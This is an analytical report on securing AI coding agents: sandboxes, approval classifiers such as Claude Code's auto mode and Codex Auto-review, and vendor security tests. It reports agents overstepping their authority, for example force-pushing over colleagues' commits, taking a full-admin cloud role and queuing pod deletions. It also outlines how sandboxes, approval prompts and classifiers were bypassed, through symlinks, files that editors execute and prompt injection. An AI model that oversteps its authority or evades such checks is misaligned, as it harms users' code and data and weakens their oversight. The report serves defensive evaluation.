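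After that point, vendors have generally fixed three kinds of problem: escapes from the sandbox, actions that should have prompted the user but did not, and changes to protected configuration files. They do not count damage done in a mode that skips permission checks as a vulnerability, since the user chose that mode. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that the hacking contest Pwn2Own also excluded attacks that needed such a mode at its 2026 Berlin event, and that contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products.

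Nine of the ten missing-prompt vulnerabilities that Plaskett lists were in Claude Code. Most arose because its checker misjudged commands that were supposed to be safe. Researchers may have examined Claude Code more closely, but it also relies more heavily on such checks because its sandbox is off by default.

The line is reasonable for a mode with a danger warning in its name. It is less convincing for folder trust, because a developer who wants to look at an unfamiliar project will often agree to trust it without reading every settings file. Plaskett acknowledges this risk.

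### When other software runs the agent's files

A sandboxed agent can follow every restriction and still cause code to run outside the sandbox. For example, a developer's editor may look for a Python interpreter in the project folder and start whichever one it finds. If the agent can change that interpreter, it can choose what the editor runs.

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven findings by the security company Pillar in four products:

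| Product | What failed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | An extension ran a Python interpreter that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor's Git integration ran code through settings in the project | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | An automatic command in the project's configuration ran without a sandbox | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had written | Google downgraded it |
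| Codex | A command approved as read-only could have other effects | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could direct Docker, a service with wider access to the laptop | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed anything its rules did not forbid, including ways to run code outside it | Google downgraded it |

In the first four cases, the agent prepared something that trusted software later ran. The Docker case is similar, except that the agent contacted the outside software directly. The last case is better described as a faulty sandbox. In each case, code could run beyond the limits the user expected, often on a machine that also held source code, login keys and cloud tokens.

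Google considered both Antigravity issues hard to exploit, partly because the user would have to trust a malicious repository. Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either. Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs, so it has a reason to stress them, but the other vendors' fixes support its general point.

Vendors can protect files that other programs will execute, or make those programs run under the same restrictions as the agent. Protecting files by name is unreliable. One of the Cursor findings relied on Git accepting a folder as a repository even if it doesn't have the usual name. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) proposes protecting the files that make Git or an editor treat a folder as something to run, whatever the folder is called.

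### When the approved file is not the one that changes

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, which can be anywhere on the machine. A program that writes to the link may change that other file instead. In Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, researchers planted such a link in a project and gave it the name of an ordinary settings file. When the user approved a change to the settings, the agent changed a file outside the project. An attacker could use such a link to add a key to the list that the machine accepts for remote logins, and so get lasting access to it.

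Wiz found versions of the problem in six products. Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed the name of the link when they asked for approval. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf offered to undo the change only after writing it, when the attacker's key was already in place. Augment didn't ask for approval. Amazon, Cursor and Google have released fixes. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not released fixes when Wiz published.

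Claude Code correctly identified the file behind the link in its written reasoning, but its approval prompt showed only the harmless name. Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz later found that versions 2.1.173 and newer warn about such links. Anthropic replied that it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before receiving the report. That seems to conflict with Wiz's list of affected versions, which includes the later 2.1.42.

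Anthropic's argument relies too heavily on the user's approval. A user who agrees to change one file has not agreed to change another, and the software can check where a link leads before it asks. Plaskett also describes protecting files outside the project as the vendor's job under the usual division of responsibility. SecurityWeek notes that Google, which makes Antigravity, one of the affected products, owns Wiz. But Wiz listed Antigravity's flaw as critical, and Amazon and Cursor also treated the problem as a vulnerability.

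To fix this, the software should find the file the link points to, show it to the user, and write nothing until the user answers. It should also confirm that the link still points to the same file when it makes the change.

### Defenses that researchers have tested together

For a long time, researchers could not tell a company choosing between stricter permissions and a stronger sandbox how each performed against the same attacks. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and the systems around them, published between 2023 and 2026. Five proposed ways to isolate an agent and six proposed ways to control its access, but none of the 11 compared its system with one from the other group on a shared set of attacks.

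The review identifies other omissions that bear on how far to trust published results:

- **Weak rules:** One study collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that 69.0–98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The papers on isolation and access control did not test their own systems against those bypasses.
- **Wrong policies:** Every enforcement system assumed that someone had written the correct policy.
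- **Overeager agents:** In another study, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed a statement of what the user had authorized. No access-control paper addressed such actions.

Rashidi did not search exhaustively, and eight of the review's 17 categories contain only one paper, so the review may have missed relevant work. Since it appeared, researchers have also begun to make direct comparisons. Singh and Srinivasa's experiment is one, and *AgentBouncer* compares its own defense with representatives of several other types.

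Commey ran the same 74 attacks, including replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents, against several setups. Against a list of permitted tools, 66 attacks succeeded. Adding the kind of command sandbox that existing products use reduced this to 56. Commey's own system, ZTAC, lets the agent reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, which identifies the actual object before deciding whether to allow access. Two attacks succeeded against ZTAC, and it held 14 more for a person to review.

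The large difference suggests that a conventional sandbox leaves many routes open, including the two kinds that Pillar and Wiz reported. But Commey designed both ZTAC and the attack suite, and the prototype runs only on macOS. During development, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC. Seven were mismatches between a name and an object, the problem ZTAC was built to solve. In ordinary use, ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer workflows.

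### What a tight sandbox costs

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of lost work. They ran 12 models, each inside a coding agent, on 89 terminal tasks. In the open setting, the agent had full administrator rights and an unrestricted network. In the strictest setting, it ran as an ordinary user and could contact only approved hosts and write only to a few folders.

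Under the strictest policy, every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 kept the most of its success but had the largest increase in cost. Agents learned of each restriction only when something failed. Most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, not runs that stopped early.

Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. They can account for at most 7.9 points of any model's loss, so any larger loss includes tasks the agent could still have completed another way. For 32 other tasks, the benchmark's own solution stopped working, but the researchers found another that complied with the policy.

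For the two models with detailed results, removing administrator rights lowered scores more than the network and file limits did. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 15.3 of its 18 points when only those rights were removed. Grok 4.5 lost 9 points at that stage and did slightly better under the strictest policy, although with three trials per task the improvement may be chance. The benchmark's tasks are designed for an agent that controls the whole machine. On a developer's laptop, where an agent normally runs as an ordinary user, tighter file and network limits might reduce performance less than they did in the headline figures.

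A company can recover lost work by making exceptions, but each one gives the agent some of its reach back. On the laptop, common exceptions would include:

| Exception | Work it permits | Reach it restores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacting a package registry | Installing dependencies | Running strangers' installation scripts with a network connection |
| Contacting the code-hosting site | Fetching and publishing code | Sending private code to someone else's account on that site |
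| Using Docker | Building software and starting test databases | Anything Docker can reach on the laptop |
| Running one command without the sandbox | Whatever the sandbox blocked | Everything the developer's account can reach, for as long as the command runs |

Secrets can leak through even a carefully chosen exception. Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC hid a secret in traffic to a host that the policy allowed. Commey had excluded preventing this kind of leak from the system's goals.

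*Sandlock* (2026) suggests dividing a task into stages with different limits, because installing a package requires network access that the tests should not have. If the login fix needs a new package, the first stage could contact the registry but read no secrets. The second could run the tests offline. A broker could then publish the change to one branch, using a token that the agent never sees. A malicious package could still alter the project during either of the first two stages, so the developer's editor should not automatically run anything in the project.

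Stages help most when the team knows the steps in advance. Every product Plaskett reviewed lets the agent request an exception when it hits an unexpected block, usually by asking the developer to let the action run outside the sandbox. The developer then has to judge whether completing a download, for example, justifies restoring access that the company deliberately removed.

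## Who approves an action: people and automatic checks

When a sandbox blocks a command, the developer often decides whether to run it outside the sandbox with one click on a prompt that interrupts their other work. Several coding agents now leave most of these decisions to an approval classifier instead.

### What an approval has to cover

To consent to an action, a person has to know what the agent will do, what it will act on, and the likely result. In the GhostApproval findings, users knew the action but not the target, because the approval prompt named one file and the agent changed another.

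Anthropic describes a harder case from its tests of Claude Code's classifier. A user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes waiting for review). The agent tried to force-push, which replaces a branch's history on the server with the agent's own version and removes from the branch any commits (saved changes) that exist only on the server. The classifier identified the force-push as dangerous but treated the user's request as permission.

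| Consent must cover | What "Clean up the PR" establishes |
| --- | --- |
| The action | Little: it could mean fixing the formatting, rewriting the description or combining commits |
| The target | The pull request, and by implication its branch |
| The likely effects | Nothing about whose commits might disappear |

The user may well have wanted a force push. Cleaning up a pull request often means combining many small commits into one, and if the branch is already on the server, that requires overwriting its history. Little can go wrong if nobody else has worked on the branch. But if a colleague has added a fix, the force push removes it, and a user who didn't know about the fix can't have agreed to lose it. The agent could check for such commits and mention them when it asks for approval.

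Anthropic's current documentation describes a stricter test. Auto mode, the setting that uses the classifier, blocks force pushes by default. To lift the block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers only one action. Even a user who names the right branch may not know about the colleague's fix.

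Sometimes the text of a command doesn't reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a project. What it deletes depends on a file of build instructions in the project, so the same command removes only files that the build can recreate in one workspace but deletes the source code and its history in another.

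The Caper system runs each command in a container and shows a model what the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In 102 tasks with harmful behavior hidden inside a tool, harm occurred 7.8% of the time with Caper and at least 35.3% of the time with each of six existing systems. Caper runs commands without outside network access because restoring files can't unsend a message.

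An approver also can't reliably enforce limits that nobody has stated. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans, which Claude Code presents before it starts editing. In March, Anthropic had reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts.

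The 97% alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 prompts were for safe commands, a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. Anthropic's data on settings are better evidence of fatigue, because they show how many users arrange not to be asked:

| Setting or choice | Share |
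| --- | --- |
| Wrote a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allows any shell command | 5% |
| Allows any program in a language such as Python | Another 43% |
| Has bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Starts with permission checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

Permission to run any Python program is almost as broad as permission to run any command, because a Python program can delete files and contact servers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did. The 62% also combines a drastic choice with a milder one, since "don't ask again" may cover only one harmless kind of command.

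Developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be approving out of fatigue.

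Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%).

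Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent changed, less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without reviewing them closely. This fits the idea that people review better when they can see something concrete, but it doesn't prove that diffs make people careful.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and has since extended it to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In outline, it handles a proposed action as follows:

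1. The software applies the user's "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules. Auto mode sets aside the broadest "allow" rules, such as permission to run any Python program, so that those commands can't skip the classifier.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the software allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, with exceptions such as protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a fast filter, which gives a yes-or-no answer without explaining it. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
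4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns why and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent's arguments from influencing the classifier's decisions and keeps text planted on a web page from reaching it directly. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had plainly requested.

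But the classifier may lack facts it needs. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since supplied some of these facts. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. This helps the classifier find hidden effects, but also exposes it to any misleading text in the script. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

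Users of Claude Code can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier treats these as a reason to block an action, but it rereads the conversation for each check, so a limit can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a "deny" rule.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the filter alone and then the full classifier:

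| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one for a company because it comes from agents that were trying to help on real work.

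It is also the least precise, because 17% of 52 is only nine actions. Using the Wilson method, with *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval is:

```
(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
= (0.173 + 0.037 ± 0.109) / 1.074
= 9% to 30%
```

The same method gives about 4% to 7% for the synthetic leaks, a much narrower range for a more artificial test.

The interval for real actions assumes that the 52 were a random sample, but they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. The miss rate also depends on how clear the user's requests are. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

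### The study of 1,053 testers

For the August study, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. Its published figures are enough to work out the full comparison:

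| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and let 110 through.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Still, the decline fits what developers told Salerno and colleagues about becoming less careful.

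The setting makes it harder to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, and had no colleagues' work or customer data to lose. An engineer connected to a production database has more reason to read a prompt. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

People did much better in the simulated-day study from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants who decided on every action answered only 18 prompts each and blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. They were not software professionals, and an unrequested email differs from a dangerous shell command, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. But the gap suggests that the conditions of Anthropic's study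 strongly affected its result.

The same experiment shows that writing rules in advance doesn't always help. Participants who did so blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of those actions when prompted.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to data use, for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested.

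This evidence comes from people's own projects, but they were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it, and people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if the people in them are better at preventing it.

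The percentages also don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the auto mode ones:

| Mode | Flagged sessions | Share with serious harm | Sessions with serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto | 3,000 | 2.4% | 72 |

In this invented example, auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. The opposite pattern of flagging would make auto mode look even better than it does now. Without the flagging rates, the comparison is only weak evidence that auto mode itself prevents harm.

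### Careful reviewers

Overall, the evidence gives good reason to think that auto mode is safer than approving prompts out of habit. Willison agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behavior, but he notes that the classifier allowed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation.

The case against manual approval is much weaker for careful reviewers. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Neither August comparison separates such people from everyone else. But reading every prompt is hard to keep up, and the surveys suggest that many people who consider themselves careful don't do it.

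Human review may therefore do more good if a company reserves it for a few consequential actions. Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article already work this way. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for coding but personally checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An "ask" rule can force a prompt in auto mode, and people are more likely to read that prompt properly when they see fewer routine ones. The prompt will be more useful if it shows the action's exact target and any effects the software can determine in advance.

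### Why a classifier doesn't reduce access

Turning on auto mode doesn't change an agent's credentials. The agent on the developer's laptop can still reach the same 42 remote resources, including the production database. The classifier only allows or blocks individual actions. If it allows a dangerous one, the damage depends on what the agent can reach, as it does after a successful prompt injection.

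Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper program secretly copies the user's data. A classifier might well miss this, because the user wanted the tests to run and the download looks like routine preparation. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent such an attack, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

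An agent with narrower access can still make mistakes. If it needs permission to delete branches, it can delete the wrong ones. A classifier may catch that mistake, so it remains useful after a company has removed every permission the task doesn't need. A fixed limit is more dependable for actions that no legitimate task requires. For example, a company can set its code-hosting service to reject force pushes to shared branches, which would stop the agent from overwriting their history that way even if the classifier treated "Clean up the PR" as permission.

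## Security assessments published by coding-agent vendors

Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions in March and 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, according to Anthropic's own measurements. A company choosing a coding agent often has little besides vendors' own figures to go on, because few customers can run hundreds of attacks on a product before adopting it. Vendors have also begun to publish results from outside testers. How much these results prove depends on the kind of assessment.

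### Four kinds of evidence

| Kind | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design description | Which actions a control checks, and with what information | How well the control works |
| Attack benchmark | How often a fixed set of attacks succeeds against one version | How often new attacks would succeed |
| Code audit | Specific faults in the software, and often their cause | Faults the auditors missed, and how often anyone would trigger the ones they found |
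| Observational report | What people noticed in real use | Unnoticed harm, and what would have happened without the control |

A design description can show a reader where to look for gaps. For example, when Claude Code hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's classifier treats the main agent's instruction as a user's, so any task would look authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction before the handoff. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results come back, but only adds a warning if it finds a problem. The description does not include failure rates for either check.

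Benchmarks produce failure rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* is a public set of 45 coding samples, 35 with planted instructions and 10 without. The agent works in a container that has no network connection and contains fake secrets as markers. Other researchers can run the same cases on other agents. But ten harmless samples are too few to measure false alarms well, and a container without a network is very different from a developer's laptop.

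Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. These are serious mistakes from real work, but Anthropic selected three cases in which auto mode succeeded, so they can't be used to calculate how often it catches such actions.

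Anthropic also reports that the classifier issued a denial in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But a denial can be a false alarm, so more false alarms would also raise this percentage.

### Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test

Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and Codex, and published the results in August 2026. The firm used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen credentials.

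The test covered Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. It ran each product with its approval classifier and again with permission checks off. Anthropic published rates, and the counts below assume 720 attempts for each model in each mode:

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Claude models with permission checks bypassed | 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
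| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Full Access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The second row shows that the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode. If auto mode had no effect, both successful attacks would still fall in the bypassed runs about a quarter of the time by chance. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resist these attacks, but the zero is very weak evidence about how much the classifier adds.

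The difference between modes is much larger for Codex, where attacks succeeded about 69% less often in Auto-review than in Full Access. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the improvement could come from the sandbox, the reviewer or both.

#### How fair the comparison was

Both products used the same browser integration, which Trajectory Labs built as a thin layer over ordinary Chrome functions. This removes one possible source of unfairness, but it also leaves out the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, so Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model rather than all the protections a customer has. The integration probably matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's models were more vulnerable on browser tasks.

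The attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is absent from the published results, so none of the models in the results faced attacks adapted to it. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might carry over better to other Claude models, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist whatever worked on Opus 4.7. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

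The models also ran at different reasoning efforts, with GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum and the Claude models at "high". The 42 successes against Codex could come from as few as five scenarios that worked nearly every time, or from dozens that worked occasionally. A vendor could fix five reliable attacks much more easily than a general weakness.

Codex has also changed since the test. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released version 0.146.1 on 5 August, with safer automatic-review defaults for models that have strong hacking skills. Anthropic acknowledges that a newer version of Auto-review could change the results. The 5.83% figure is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two products today.

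#### The statistics of zero

No successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. One way to find an upper limit is to ask how high the rate could be before a run of zeros became surprising. If *p* is the success rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

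```
720 independent attempts:   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%
72 independent scenarios:   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72)  ≈ 4%
```

The second line applies if repeating a scenario adds no information. For example, if the model recognizes a particular trick every time it sees it, the second to tenth runs only repeat the first result, and the test has 72 useful results instead of 720. Testing three Claude models doesn't increase that number, because they all faced the same scenarios.

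The truth is probably somewhere between. Statisticians can describe how alike the repeats are with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With 10 runs per scenario, the effective number of attempts is:

```
720 / (1 + 9ρ)
```

If *ρ* is 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 2.3%. Adding scenarios would lower the bound much more reliably than repeating the existing ones more times.

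At a success rate of 0.4%, the company from the earlier example, whose agents read 400 hostile documents a year, should expect between one and two successful attacks a year, with about an 80% chance of at least one. At 4%, it should expect 16. The true rate for attacks like these may be far below either figure, but the test can't rule out either one.

The 4% bound covers only attacks that resemble the 72 scenarios. The test didn't sample attacks designed for Opus 5 by someone who had studied how auto mode works. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode with an 80% success rate. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark averages over a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger was looking for a single attack that works.

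### Apollo Research's test of the classifier

Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, tested auto mode's classifier, about which Trajectory Labs' results provide little evidence. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier caught them. Because the harmful actions were already in the records, a model's own resistance to attacks couldn't hide a weak classifier. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broader range of failures.

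Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and some recommendations. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested the classifier on separate attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making its changes, so the separate set is the better test. There, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic doesn't give the miss rate for this set alone. If it also started at 12%, the result for every 1,000 attacks would be:

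```
previously missed, still missed:   120 × 0.5   =  60
previously caught, now missed:     880 × 0.02  ≈  18
total                                          ≈  78, or 7.8%
```

This is close to the combined 7%, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. But "about half" is a rough figure, and the article doesn't give the number of attacks in the sets.

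A retest should include attacks that the previous version stopped, because rerunning only the failures would have found 60 misses and overlooked the 18 new ones. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### OpenAI's results for Codex Auto-review

Codex's Auto-review, which is separate from the Cursor feature with the same name, uses a second agent to decide whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and OpenAI's own tests of it.

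An example from use inside OpenAI covers 10,000 actions. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked the reviewer about the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The high approval rate measures convenience. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. But users often approve dangerous requests, so agreement with users is weak evidence of safety. For safety, OpenAI mostly used synthetic cases:

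| Test | Caught |
| --- | --- |
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections in all categories, including deletions and altered data | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark, counting a catch anywhere in the session | 96.1% |

Trębacz and colleagues put the 99.3% figure in the main results and the 90.2% figure in a footnote. They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. This may be right, but it means the 99.3% figure depends partly on which harms OpenAI chose to count.

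The 99.3% figure is also hard to reconcile with Trajectory Labs' results. In Full Access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded. If the reviewer had checked all of these and caught 99.3%, only about 0.13% of attacks would have succeeded, but the measured rate was 5.83%. One possible explanation is that the attacks were different, since Trajectory Labs included financial fraud and phishing. Another is that some harmful actions never reached the reviewer, which checks an action only when Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox. A browser tool might do harm without triggering such a request, although Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether this happened.

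Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command, and that the company was still working on fixes in April. They add that an agent that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. They don't expect this type of system to provide firm guarantees.

In 2025, OpenAI described a set of prompt-injection tests built for Codex and named leaked code, backdoors and deleted data as possible results of an attack. For the later GPT-5.2-Codex, it also published tests of harmful content in conversations, but said it didn't consider them representative of a coding model's real-world risk. A company worried about its repositories can reasonably skip those results.

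### Trail of Bits' audit of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* describes it as a personal assistant that runs on users' own devices and connects to their messaging services. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. Like coding agents, it runs tools and holds its user's credentials, so comparing them is useful.

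The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program for finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. Trail of Bits used AI to search the code, and its experts reviewed the results.

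The number of vulnerabilities found in OpenClaw is a poor measure of its safety, because it depends on how hard the auditors looked. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the program's first week. A product with no published audit may have just as many.

#### Faults that appear after login

The recurring causes are more informative than the total. ClawBeat lists four, which could look like this on a company's systems:

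| Fault | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Permissions didn't carry over correctly between the steps of a request | An employee with read-only access asks the agent for a change, and a later step writes it without applying the employee's limit |
| The same thing had several internal names | A rule blocks the production database under one name, but a request uses another |
| The first check didn't match the later action | The software approves one file and then changes a different one |
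| Long-running processes kept access after someone revoked it | An administrator withdraws access at 14:05, but a task that began at 14:00 continues to use it |

A stronger login would fix none of these examples, because the software applies the wrong limits after the user and the agent have logged in properly. A list of the agent's permissions wouldn't show the extra access either, because the written permissions are correct and the software fails to enforce them.

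They also undermine specific protections. Narrowing a sub-agent's authority to a single resource achieves nothing if the limit disappears at the handoff. A short-lived token does little if a process checks it once at the start and then runs for hours.

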